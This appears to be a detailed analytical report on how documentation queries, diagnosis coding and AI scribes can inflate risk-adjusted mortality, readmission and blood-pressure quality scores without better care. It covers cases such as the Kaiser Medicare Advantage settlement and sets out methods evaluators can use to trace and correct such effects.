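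The auditor should count doctors' answers as well as the queries. A validation query invites the doctor to supply more support for the diagnosis, so a hospital can use it to strengthen a claim against an insurer's challenge. If a tool sends many validation queries and doctors almost never withdraw a diagnosis in response, it may be changing records only in ways that support the hospital's claims, unless the charts were sound to begin with.

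### The Kaiser Permanente settlement

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and care provider, agreed to pay $556 million to settle a federal case about queries to doctors. The government pays private Medicare plans more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add those diagnoses to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit.

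The department also alleged that many of the added diagnoses were unrelated to the visit, that Kaiser set targets for doctors and clinics and tied bonuses to them, and that it ignored warnings from its own physicians and compliance auditors. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* puts the complaint's totals at roughly half a million diagnoses and about $1 billion in improper payments, or about $2,000 per diagnosis.

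The Department of Justice states that the claims are "allegations only", with no determination of liability. Kaiser did not admit liability, as Bloomberg's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) also reports. Kaiser said that it settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of litigation, and that the case "involved a dispute about how to interpret" Medicare's billing requirements.

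The dispute over interpretation matters because a patient can have a condition that shouldn't be recorded as a diagnosis for a particular visit. Under Medicare's rules, a plan can attach a diagnosis to an outpatient visit only if the condition needed or affected care at that visit. For example, a man may have diabetes that his doctor never considered when he came in with a sprained wrist. One of the whistleblowers, a former Kaiser employee who trained doctors in coding, alleged that some added conditions had gone untreated at the visit and that others didn't exist.

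The 2026 ACDIS/AHIMA guidelines address the practice described in the complaint. The draft defines "mining" as systematically searching old records for diagnoses to import when nothing in the current visit prompted the search, and it calls the practice inappropriate. HCC Buddy confirms that the final version keeps this rule. A specialist may still consult old records to interpret something in the current one, for example by using earlier kidney tests to stage a kidney disease that the doctor has already noted.

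Evaluators can also separate queries answered during a hospital stay from those answered after discharge, if the hospital keeps the time of each answer. A query that reaches a doctor during the stay can change the patient's treatment by drawing the doctor's attention to an overlooked condition. A query answered after discharge can't have changed care during that stay. It may help the next doctor, but it affects the score for the earlier stay only by changing what was recorded.

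### The case for queries

Defenders of queries rightly point out that doctors do leave diagnoses out, as they did with acute kidney injury at Robert Packer Hospital. These omissions mislead the next clinician as well as the coder. The first reason to query in the ACDIS/AHIMA draft is that the evidence supports a diagnosis nobody has documented. Remer complains about leading prompts but is "completely supportive" of real-time documentation work. If a hospital starts with many missing diagnoses and few false ones, even one-sided queries will make its records more accurate, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

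That may be enough for a hospital that wants to know how sick its patients are, but not for one that wants to know whether they are doing better than last year, because doctors answered fewer queries last year. If last year's count of patients with a given condition was 400 too low and this year's is 100 too low, the count rises by 300 even though the same number of patients had the condition in both years.

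The hospital can keep the better records and still limit the damage to its evaluation by calculating this year's score twice, once with all diagnoses and once without those added through a query. The second calculation removes too much, since doctors would have recorded some of those diagnoses unprompted. If only the first score is better than last year's, the improvement may have come from the queries.

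## Diagnosis coding and inflated expected outcomes

The diagnosis codes that raise a hospital's expected deaths also affect what insurers pay it. A coding tool bought to raise revenue can therefore also lower the hospital's adjusted death rate.

### What a code changes

Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, pays a fixed price for most hospital stays, based mainly on the illness or operation. Many illnesses have up to three severity tiers. The lowest is for patients with no significant complication or coexisting illness, the next is for patients who have one, and the highest is for patients who have a major one. A single code can decide the tier. If the pneumonia patient in the query example has no other recorded conditions, her doctor moves the stay from the lowest tier to the highest by clicking "acute hypoxic respiratory failure".

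In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients. The monthly payment for each member is a base amount multiplied by the member's risk score, which is the sum of a weight for age and sex and a weight for each group of recorded diagnoses. Suppose a woman's age and sex contribute 0.40, her diabetes 0.20 and her heart failure 0.35. Her score is 0.95, so a plan that gets $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1 gets $950 for her. If nobody records her heart failure, the plan gets $600. Dai and colleagues point out that her doctor benefits from the higher score only if the doctor's contract with the plan entitles the doctor to a share of the extra revenue.

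Quality measures need a different number, the chance that a patient will die or return to the hospital. Statisticians usually estimate it with logistic regression, fitted to the records of many hospitals. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, used age, sex and between 25 and 39 yes-or-no diagnosis variables, depending on the condition. For patient i, with predicted risk pᵢ, such a model has the form

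log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + … + bₖxᵢₖ.

For a diagnosis, x is 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Each recorded diagnosis therefore multiplies the patient's predicted odds of dying by a fixed factor. A diagnosis that raises the predicted risk from 2% to 4.5% multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

The hospital's expected deaths are the sum of these predicted risks, so if O of its n patients die,

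observed-to-expected ratio = O / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

Medicare's readmission penalty uses a variant that replaces the hospital's actual count with a blend of that count and the national average, according to *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The blend gives the average more weight for small hospitals, where a few unlucky cases could otherwise decide the score.

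### Ten extra expected deaths

Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients and 50 die. A simplified risk model uses only one diagnosis, with a predicted risk of death of 4.5% for patients who have it on record and 2% for everyone else. Doctors have recorded it for 400 patients. Expected deaths are 400 × 0.045 + 1,600 × 0.02 = 50, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.00.

The hospital then installs a tool that prompts doctors to record the diagnosis for another 400 patients. Expected deaths become 800 × 0.045 + 1,200 × 0.02 = 60. If 50 patients still die, the ratio falls to 0.83, and the hospital appears to have 17% fewer deaths than expected, even though the tool hasn't saved anyone.

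The ratio falls to 0.83 even if all 400 new diagnoses are true. The model's 2% figure came from hospitals where doctors often missed the diagnosis, so it is an average over patients without the condition and patients who had it but were never coded. Once the tool codes the patients who have the condition, the remaining uncoded patients have a risk below 2%, but the model still assigns them 2%. It therefore counts the extra risk of the newly coded patients twice, once in their own predictions and once in the average for everyone else.

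### When every hospital codes more

Statisticians can correct this by refitting the model to newer data. Suppose nearly all hospitals adopt the tool and look like the one above, while one hospital with identical patients and care keeps its old coding habits. The table shows the result of a refit in two cases. In the first, the newly coded patients are no sicker than other patients without the diagnosis. In the second, they are as sick as the patients who already had it on record.

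| | New diagnoses add no information | New diagnoses are true |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death risk of newly coded patients | 2% | 4.5% |
| Refitted risk with the diagnosis | 3.25% | 4.5% |
| Refitted risk without it | 2% | 1.17% |
| Expected deaths at an adopting hospital | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths at the holdout | 45 | 36.7 |
| Ratio at the holdout | 1.11 | 1.36 |

The adopters return to 1.00 and lose their advantage. The holdout, which has changed nothing, now looks 11% or 36% worse than average. It looks worst when the new codes are true, because the refitted model then treats a missing code as good evidence of health, which it isn't at the holdout.

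Refitting also makes it harder to follow hospitals over time. Each refit resets the national ratio to about 1.00, so if every hospital really did save more lives, the refitted ratios would not show it.

Hospitals that code less lose money in much the same way. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to lower their base rates once richer documentation has pushed up billing. Late adopters would then get the lower rates without having had the earlier gains. Some insurers already cut individual claims. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many bills for the two most complex levels of office visit by one level, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The providers without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop with insurers, health systems and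 vendors.

### Readmission penalties, before AI

Medicare's readmission program shows how much diagnosis coding can change a national statistic. Congress created the program in March 2010, and from October 2012 Medicare fined hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days of treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell, mostly before the first fines.

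In 2018, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the reduction in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses. University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* summarizes their study, which covered 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. Secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at the 3,259 hospitals subject to the penalties and by 20% at 1,115 exempt hospitals. The researchers could not tell whether hospitals had begun to exaggerate or had previously recorded too little. One of them, Andrew Ryan, thought under-coding before the program was possible but noted the "long history" of providers raising coded severity when it pays.

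To inflate its patients' risk, though, a hospital would have had to start coding more aggressively at earlier visits. Ody and colleagues explain that Medicare drew the diagnoses for its readmission model from claims in the year before the admission and ignored many that appeared only during the admission.

Ody and colleagues found a more mundane explanation in the format of hospital claims. Until the end of 2010, the standard electronic claim had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and 81% of the admissions they examined from November 2010 used every space. In January 2011, Medicare encouraged hospitals to switch to a format with room for 25. That month, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more diagnoses.

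To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the readmission rate twice, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two versions were almost identical until December 2010. After the law passed, the decline in readmissions sped up by 1.04 percentage points a year when all diagnoses were counted, but by only 0.54 when nine were. The program may not have caused even that smaller improvement, because once the researchers allowed for different starting rates, readmissions fell about as fast for patients and hospitals that the penalties didn't cover.

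The nine-code version is an approximation, since nobody knows exactly which diagnoses hospitals would have submitted on the old form. It is still persuasive because hospitals tended to list the diagnoses that mattered most for risk near the top both before and after the switch. A hospital can use the same double calculation for diagnoses added through queries. Publishing observed and expected events separately is an even simpler check. In the worked example, readers would see that the ratio improved only because expected deaths rose to 60, while actual deaths stayed at 50.

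### Evidence that AI raises coding intensity

Research on AI scribes mostly examines what doctors bill for outpatient visits, not the diagnoses used in hospital mortality models. It is relevant to those models only indirectly, by showing whether scribes change coding at all.

In the best-designed study, from UCSF, Holmgren and colleagues followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, from January 2023 to April 2025. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among doctors who had not adopted one, which removes fixed differences between doctors and trends that affected everyone. Billing in the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption. Afterwards, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units in which Medicare prices a doctor's services) a week. UCSF reports that this was a 5.8% rise and that adopters also saw 2.8% more patients a week.

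Taken at face value, the estimates imply that extra visits explain about half of the additional billing. The other half comes from more units per visit, the part that could reflect coding. This split is rough because the 95% confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week, and the top of that range would account for nearly all of the increase. A separate analysis of individual visits did find that units per visit rose slightly, by 0.04.

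Doctors at UCSF chose whether and when to use a scribe, so something else may have changed for them at the same time. For example, a doctor might adopt one just as she decides to take on more patients. The study also adjusted for illness using an index calculated from the diagnoses recorded over the previous year. For visits some months after adoption, a scribe may have helped write those diagnoses. If the scribes made patients look sicker in their records, the adjustment would have hidden part of the rise in billing.

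Insurers denied claims from doctors who adopted the scribe no more often than claims from other doctors. This is weak evidence that the codes were accurate, because insurers check claims largely against the note, which the scribe drafted.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* (2026) reports much larger changes but has a much weaker design. Trilliant, a health data company, used insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced that they use AI scribes. It measured the share of office visits that doctors billed at the two most complex levels. Between 2018 and 2024, this share rose at all six systems, by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points for new patients and by about 7 to 12 points for established patients.

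Trilliant's study had no comparison group. Most of it covers years when few doctors had a scribe, because adoption sped up only in about the last two years before publication. The six systems also adopted scribes at different times, and the analysis does not match the changes to those dates. New billing rules in 2021 also let doctors choose the level of a visit by its total time or the difficulty of the decisions. Trilliant's earlier work found that, in physician offices nationally, the share of visits at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

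The Peterson institute is more confident that AI is to blame. Its October 2026 report, described in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026), warns that AI billing tools are raising health spending because most American providers earn more when they bill for more. The main figures come from one health system. After it introduced a scribe, visits billed at the highest level rose 5%, and those at the level below for established patients rose 7%. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month.

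PHTI had used the same figures in April. Its footnote cites a KLAS Research study of results from customers of Suki, a scribe vendor that distributes the study on its website. PHTI mentions no comparison group. The revenue gain comes to about $12,000 a year, about four times UCSF's estimate of $3,044 per physician. Prices may explain some of the gap, because UCSF valued the extra work at Medicare rates and private insurers generally pay more. A vendor's choice of which customers to publicize may also contribute.

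Pennic also writes that claims data show an immediate surge in billing when a health system switches on an AI tool. PHTI was more careful in April, explaining that claims data did not yet capture the full effect because of reporting delays, and that insurers at its workshop had reported the immediate increase. Insurers see many claims, so their impression is some evidence, but they also have a financial interest in the answer.

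Even a real effect may not be specific to AI, because human scribes also seem to increase recorded work. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, randomly assigned human scribes to some of its clinics. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* found that the pilot raised cardiologists' output by about 25 relative value units per full-time post and added about 8 visits.

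Dai and colleagues cite one figure closer to a risk model. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage risk scores after adopting Abridge's scribe, according to Abridge's own blog. The evidence is even thinner for hospital stays, and Holmgren treats the revenue effect of inpatient scribes as an open question in Healthcare Brew. None of these studies measured expected deaths, so a claim that AI scribes have already inflated them would be a guess, though a reasonable one.

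### Correction or inflation

Trilliant thinks the extra coding is probably a correction. In its view, doctors used to under-code because they wrote incomplete notes, coded poorly or feared prosecution for overbilling, and software that follows the coding rules now records what they left out. Trilliant adds that fraud on this scale would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems. But codes could be inflated without a conspiracy, because vendors that sell to hospitals all have the same incentive to support higher codes.

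In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, concedes that there is no hard evidence either way and says that hospitals are the company's main customers. The other parties are no more neutral. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that insurers' studies attribute higher costs to the tools, while the tools' makers blame the billing system.

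A researcher could get some evidence on whether the newly coded patients are as sick as their codes imply by tracking how many of them die. In the worked example, about 18 of the 400 should die if they are as sick as the patients who already had the diagnosis, and about 8 if they are no sicker than everyone else. The researcher would need to pool data from many hospitals, perhaps a hundred, because one hospital's figures would be too noisy to show the difference. The researcher would also have to allow for treatment, because patients will look healthier than they were if doctors act on the new diagnosis and prevent deaths. Counting only diagnoses that doctors added after discharge would avoid most of this problem.

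An AI scribe may well add diagnoses that coders would call corrections but that still exaggerate patients' risk. For example, it can pick up a mild case of heart failure that no doctor would previously have bothered to write down. The diagnosis is true, but the model's weight for heart failure comes from patients who were ill enough for someone to notice.

Another test is whether patients were treated for the coded condition. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes how the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association applied this test to anemia codes after childbirth. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing randomly chosen recordings with the signed notes. That would catch a condition the scribe invented, provided the audit takes place before the vendor deletes the audio, but it can't show whether a condition someone mentioned was real or serious.

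The trend over time should also help show whether a rise in recorded illness is a correction of earlier under-coding. Doctors can have missed only a limited number of true diagnoses, so a correction should level off. If recorded illness keeps rising for years while deaths and treatment stay flat, under-coding becomes an implausible explanation.

### Building a risk model that is harder to move

Risk models can exclude some of the codes that a tool is most likely to add. A common approach is to count only conditions that the patient had on arrival, which American hospitals mark on their claims. Otherwise, a hospital could get credit for its own mistakes, because pneumonia that a patient caught on the ward would raise the hospital's expected deaths as though she had arrived with it.

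The rule has little effect on chronic illness missing from the record, which is most of what a documentation tool can find. If a scribe first records diabetes on day three, it still counts because the patient already had it on day one. The mark is also a judgment based on the notes, and a query can change it, as in the earlier example of a pneumonia that first appeared on an X-ray on the second day.

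Medicare's readmission model went further by relying largely on the previous year's claims, which would keep a tool that works only on the current admission from raising a patient's predicted risk. But many health systems now use scribes in their outpatient clinics, and a diagnosis from a clinic visit in March can raise a patient's predicted risk when she comes into the hospital in October. The model then only delays the coding effect, and the ratio may start to improve several months after the tool arrives, when an evaluator has stopped looking for that effect.

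Using laboratory values in place of codes is a stronger defense. A model that uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, gives a patient with failing kidneys the same predicted risk whether or not anyone writes "acute kidney injury". The residents' work on that diagnosis at Robert Packer Hospital would not have changed such a model's predictions. The codes have to be removed, though, because an added diagnosis can still raise the expected deaths if the model uses codes alongside laboratory values.

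Laboratory values could not replace every diagnosis code in most models, because no routine blood test measures dementia or how far a cancer has spread. Statisticians also have to decide how to handle patients who were never tested. If they treat a missing result as normal, a tool that prompts more testing will uncover more abnormal results and raise expected deaths, even if diagnosis coding stays the same.

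Medicare Advantage has a particular problem with diagnoses that insurers find by reviewing old charts. In April 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published its final rules for 2027 payments. The rules exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, except for members who switch insurers. RISE defines unlinked diagnoses as those not tied to a specific medical encounter, and expects the change to matter most for insurers that rely heavily on them. The rules also exclude diagnoses from audio-only visits, according to Tiber Creek Group (2026).

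The change probably won't do much about AI scribes, because a diagnosis that a scribe drafts during an office visit is tied to that visit. So is a diagnosis that a doctor adds to the note of a past visit after a query, the practice alleged in the Kaiser case. If anything, the rule gives insurers a reason to look for diagnoses during office visits, where ambient tools are already in use, rather than in old records.

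CMS also dropped its plan for a new risk model. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports that CMS will keep the current model, which it built from the 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs of patients in traditional Medicare. Those records predate the spread of AI scribes, so the model's weights reflect how doctors coded without them. The worked example has the same mismatch, but there it affects expected deaths instead of payments.

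To offset heavier coding by private plans, CMS will keep cutting their risk scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. Because the cut is the same for every plan, a plan whose coding has inflated its scores by 15% still ends up with scores about 8% too high, while a plan that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does loses the full 5.9%.

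## Tracing a quality measure back to the fields AI can write

Diagnosis codes can change a quality score even when no risk model is involved. Medicare's measure of blood pressure control, for example, isn't adjusted for how sick patients are. A clinic's score is the percentage of its patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading is low enough. But which patients are counted depends on the diagnoses in their records, so a tool that adds diagnoses can change the score. Because the rules are public, an outsider can work out which parts of the score a given AI tool could affect.

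### The parts of an electronic measure

Blood pressure control is an electronic clinical quality measure (eCQM), so software computes it from EHR data according to a published specification. CMS's *Guide for Reading Electronic Clinical Quality Measures (eCQMs)* (2026) explains the parts of a measure. The initial population is everyone who might be eligible, such as adults with a certain diagnosis and a visit that year. The denominator is all or part of that group. Exclusions remove patients for whom the measure makes no sense, and the numerator is the remaining patients who meet the standard. Some measures also allow exceptions for patients who missed the standard for a good reason, such as an allergy to the recommended drug.

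For most purposes, the score is

numerator / (denominator − exclusions − exceptions).

The eCQI Resource Center's *CMS165 v14.0.000 eCQM Flow* (2025) gives an example with 100 patients in the denominator. Excluding 20 leaves 80, of whom 40 meet the standard, so the score is 40/80, or 50%.

According to CMS's *Electronic Clinical Quality Measure (eCQM) Logic and Implementation Guidance* (2026), the software applies exclusions before it checks whether a patient met the standard, and applies exceptions only to patients who did not meet it. An exception can therefore only raise a score, while an exclusion can raise or lower it. The blood pressure measure has exclusions but no exceptions.

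Each part of the measure refers to data elements, which pair a type of entry with a list of codes. "Laboratory Test, Order" and "Laboratory Test, Performed" are different types, so ordering a test doesn't count as having a result. A query combines the elements using words such as "and", "during" and "overlaps".

The query defines which data the software needs but not how to extract them from a particular EHR. Someone at the clinic or its software vendor has to decide which on-screen field supplies each data element. Those decisions, called the mapping, partly determine what an AI tool can change.

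### Every input to the blood pressure measure

The 2026 version of the measure, CMS165v14, covers patients aged 18 to 85 who had a visit during the year and a diagnosis of essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure, in the first six months of that year. A patient passes if the most recent reading is below 140 systolic and below 90 diastolic, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *Controlling High Blood Pressure*. The 2027 version keeps these rules. CMS posted it in May 2026, but clinicians can't report it until CMS adopts it through formal rulemaking, according to CMS's *Now Available* (2026).

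Suppose a clinic's AI tool drafts notes, suggests diagnoses and visit codes, charts vital signs that staff speak aloud, and reminds staff to repeat high readings. The table shows the main way the tool could change each input to the measure. "Selective collection" means the tool influences only whether or when someone obtains the value. The inputs come from *CMS165v13*, a draft of the full query for 2025 by NCQA, which maintains the measure.

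| Input | Role in the measure | How the tool could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Sets the age limits | Not at all |
| Visit during the year | Brings the patient into the measure; phone and video visits count | Direct write, through the visit code |
| Hypertension diagnosis and its dates | Brings the patient into the measure | Direct write |
| Pregnancy or advanced kidney disease diagnosis | Excludes | Direct write |
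| Dialysis or kidney transplant | Excludes | Only through care, if the entry comes from the team that provided it |
| Hospice or palliative care entry | Excludes | Direct write or prompt |
| Frailty diagnosis, symptom or equipment | Excludes from age 81; at 66 to 80, only with advanced illness or a dementia drug | Direct write or prompt |
| Advanced illness diagnosis | Excludes frail patients aged 66 to 80 | Direct write |
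| Dementia drug | Excludes frail patients aged 66 to 80 | Only through care, if the entry comes from a prescription |
| Latest housing status | Excludes nursing home residents aged 66 and over | Prompt |
| Systolic and diastolic values | Decide whether the patient passes | Direct write if staff dictate them; selective collection if a device sends them |
| Date of the reading | The latest eligible day counts | Selective collection, or direct write if the tool charts the time |
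| Source of the reading | Must be a clinician or an automated device, though patients may report device readings | Direct write or prompt |
| Hospital or emergency visit on the same day | Disqualifies the reading | Direct write, through the visit code |

The last row can determine which blood pressure reading counts. According to ONC Project Tracking's *CQM 6429*, an official answer to a question about the 2023 version, a reading from the day of an emergency visit doesn't count, so the software uses an earlier office reading. ONC Project Tracking's *CMS165 BP taken during Observation* explains that the software recognizes such visits by checking their codes against a list.

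The mapping can also change a row in the table, turning an exclusion that should depend on care into one that AI can write directly. Amazing Charts' *CMS165v14* says users of the company's EHR can record the dialysis exclusion by putting the word "dialysis" in certain sections of the latest visit note, including the assessment and the plan, which AI scribes draft. The instructions don't mention negation, so a sentence such as "no need for dialysis" might exclude a patient who has never had it.

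A scribe has less influence in a rival system. Elation Health's *[CMS165v14] Controlling High Blood Pressure (MIPS 2026)* describes software that looks for diagnosis codes in the visit note or problem list and takes several other exclusions from tags the clinician adds to the draft note. A scribe would apparently have to suggest the right code or tag, not just add a stray word to the text.

### How the score can rise without better care

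Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in the measure and 600 have controlled blood pressure, for a score of 60%. The tool then documents exclusions for 50 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. The score rises to 600 of 950, or 63.2%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed.

The score is 63.2% whether the exclusions are right or wrong. If all 50 patients really are in palliative care, the clinic should have had that score from the start.

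Excluding patients raises the score only if a disproportionate share of them are uncontrolled. If the tool had excluded 30 controlled and 20 uncontrolled patients, the score would have stayed at 60% (570 of 950). An evaluator should therefore check how many of the newly excluded patients had high readings. Some imbalance is natural, since patients with kidney failure often have high blood pressure, but it would need an explanation if all 50 excluded patients had high readings.

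A vendor could produce that imbalance without meaning to. Elation's software shows a reminder at the top of the draft note when a patient's blood pressure is too high. If a vendor added suggested exclusions to a reminder like that, doctors would look for reasons to exclude only the patients who lower the score. The exclusions would then work like exceptions and could only raise the score.

New hypertension diagnoses can raise or lower the score. Suppose the tool finds 100 patients with undiagnosed hypertension, and only 20 of them have a latest reading below 140/90. The clinic's score falls from 60% (600 of 1,000 patients) to 56.4% (620 of 1,100). The clinic looks worse even though finding these patients is the first step towards treating them.

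Repeat readings may matter more than exclusions. If a patient has several readings on her latest eligible day, the measure uses the lowest systolic and the lowest diastolic value, even if they come from different readings. A patient who measures 150/84 and then 138/92 is above the limit both times, but she passes because the software scores her as 138/84. A reminder to repeat high readings can therefore raise the score but can't lower it. If repeats bring 60 of the 400 uncontrolled patients below the limit, the score rises from 60% to 66%.

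Repeating a high blood pressure reading can be good care, because a patient who has just hurried in from the parking lot may have temporarily high pressure, and the second reading may be closer to her usual level. But if staff repeated fewer readings last year, the two years' scores aren't comparable. A reminder to take a missing reading causes a similar problem, because the measure counts patients without a reading as uncontrolled.

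### The tracing method

The table of inputs works backward from the score to the record. An evaluator also needs to work forward from the tool, as follows:

1. Note the current versions of the tool, the measure, its code lists and the EHR mapping.
2. List every field that the tool can write or prompt someone to fill in.
3. For each field on the list, find everything that people or software derive from it, such as a code based on a sentence or a copy in the next visit's note. Add those fields to the list.
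4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops growing.
5. Mark every data element in the measure that draws on a listed field, and note whether the tool writes it, prompts it or affects its collection.
6. Calculate the score with and without the marked entries.

The fields form a graph, with an arrow from each field to every field derived from it. The final list contains the fields from step 2 and every field reachable from them along the arrows. For step 5, CMS maintains a repository that gives each element's code list and data type (CMS, *Now Available*, 2025), but the evaluator still has to get the local mapping from the clinic or vendor.

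In step 6, deleting every marked entry would remove all the hypertension diagnoses and leave no patients to score. The evaluator should instead match the old way of recording as closely as possible by ignoring exclusions that the tool suggested, using only the first reading of the day, and dropping patients who entered the measure because of the tool. The evaluator can do this only if the clinic's system stores which entries came from the tool.

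Suppose the tool leads to both 50 exclusions and 60 passes on a repeat reading, all among different patients who were originally uncontrolled. The clinic can then calculate four scores:

| | With the tool's exclusions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| With repeat readings | 660/950 = 69.5% | 660/1,000 = 66.0% |
| First readings only | 600/950 = 63.2% | 600/1,000 = 60.0% |

The clinic would report 69.5%, but 60.0% is the fairest figure to compare with last year's 60%, assuming that staff rarely repeated readings then. If that figure had been 64%, better treatment could plausibly explain the remaining four points. As with documentation queries, the strictest calculation removes too much, so the comparable score probably lies between 60.0% and 69.5%. That range is wide, but it shows how much of the reported gain could come from recording.

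### Where the trace breaks

Free text is the first difficulty. If a system searches notes for "dialysis", any tool that writes prose in them can change the measure, even without access to diagnosis codes. An evaluator who checks only structured fields would miss this.

Mappings can also differ from the current specification. Until 2024, a frail patient's advanced illness counted only if it was recorded at two outpatient encounters or one inpatient encounter, unless she took dementia medication. Since 2025, a single diagnosis has been enough, so a tool needs to add only one code. In its 2026 instructions, Elation still tells users to meet the older requirement, although its software may well apply the new one.

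The evaluator can check whether the measure uses the new rule by running it on a fictional patient who qualifies under that rule but not the old one. The same approach can reveal other hidden mappings. If changing one field in a test record changes the result, the measure depends on that field. However, this method finds only the dependencies someone thinks to test.

The trace can also miss old entries. The query counts many diagnoses if their recorded dates overlap the measurement year, so an entry that nobody closes can keep counting. A palliative care diagnosis that a tool wrongly adds in 2026 may still exclude the patient from the measure in 2028, even if the clinic has stopped using the tool. A nursing home entry likewise lasts until someone records a new housing status. When a doctor copies last year's AI-drafted assessment into today's note, the system may show only the doctor as the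 author, which makes the source harder to find.

The code lists change every year. For 2026, the list for advanced illness gained 356 codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and lost 160, according to the eCQI Resource Center. A diagnosis that a tool has suggested for years could start excluding patients from the measure on January 1. The evaluator has to repeat the trace for each version and, where possible, should score both years under the same version when comparing them.

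### What manual chart review can test

Researchers often check electronic measures by having people read the same charts, and the results vary a good deal. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* tested measures for patients with pneumonia. The computed length of antibiotic treatment was within half a day of the reviewers' figure in 91% to 97% of cases. Most exclusion criteria were also accurate. The main exception was clinical stability, which the researchers had defined less sensitively to make the measure more feasible.

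Software can miss information stored outside the fields it searches. *Testing the Use of Data Drawn from the Electronic Health Record* used 222 charts from eight sites to check whether software could tell which patients with sickle cell anemia had had an ultrasound test. Reviewers agreed with the software 98% of the time when it found a test. When it found none, they agreed only 89% of the time overall and barely more than half the time at one site. Some patients had been tested elsewhere, and staff had scanned the results into the chart as documents that the software couldn't use.

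An electronic measure can also miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. *Development and validation of a new ICD-10-based screening colonoscopy overuse measure* compared software with manual review of 511 records. The software rarely flagged an appropriate procedure (99% specificity), but it detected only 46% of the unnecessary screening colonoscopies.

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. *Assessment of a novel semi-automated dataset for large-scale surveillance*, a study of catheter complications, notes that human reviewers tend to make random errors, while semi-automated extraction mainly makes systematic errors from its programming. A systematic error may do little harm when a hospital compares itself with its own past, as long as the program and the way staff write notes stay the same, but an AI scribe changes how staff write notes.

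High agreement with chart review shows that the software read the chart correctly, but not that the chart is right or independent of the tool. If a scribe wrongly writes that a patient is on dialysis, the software and the human reviewer will both find the statement and agree. To catch the error, the reviewer would need a source that the scribe didn't write, such as the dialysis center's own records.

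### Hybrid measures

Medicare has two hybrid hospital measures, which combine EHR data with insurance claims and rely more on vital signs and laboratory results. NQF's *All Cause Admissions and Readmissions Fall Cycle 2021 SpecsTable* describes the one that estimates unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. The other estimates deaths within 30 days of admission. Hospitals had to submit EHR data for the year to June 2026 by October 1, according to CMS (2026).

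The readmission measure uses six vital signs and seven laboratory tests to adjust for how sick patients are, while the mortality measure uses four vital signs and six tests, according to CMS's *2028 Results Reporting Key Dates and Resources*. The readmission tests include creatinine, sodium and white blood cell count. The eCQI Resource Center's *Core Clinical Data Elements for the Hybrid Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure* says CMS takes the first valid result for each, often from the emergency department, because it wants to know the patient's condition on arrival.

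Using the first result means a later reading can't replace it, as it can in the blood pressure measure. A scribe first used on the ward also comes too late to affect most of these values. A scribe that charts vital signs in the emergency department could still write some of them, unless a monitor sends them directly.

AI tools can still affect the hybrid measures, because these measures keep the diagnoses from insurance claims. NQF's *Measure Worksheet 3502*, a 2019 review of the mortality measure, describes ten clinical variables that the measure's developers added to the existing claims-based adjustment. Adding a diagnosis probably has less effect than in a model based on claims alone, because the laboratory results already account for some of the patient's risk, but the worksheet doesn't measure this difference.

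A tool could also raise expected deaths just by prompting more tests, because the mortality measure, like some other models, treats missing results as normal. In the data used to develop the measure, which came from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals, 15% to 50% of surgical admissions lacked laboratory values. The developers filled each gap with a random value from the normal range, reasoning that most of these patients had come for planned surgery and had normal tests beforehand.

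Corrections to the model can also create new inputs. From the 2026 reporting period, the readmission measure flags patients who arrive on oxygen, because the treatment can make their oxygen levels look healthier than they are. The flag should make the adjustment more accurate, but it depends on someone recording that the patient was on oxygen, and a documentation tool could prompt them to do so.

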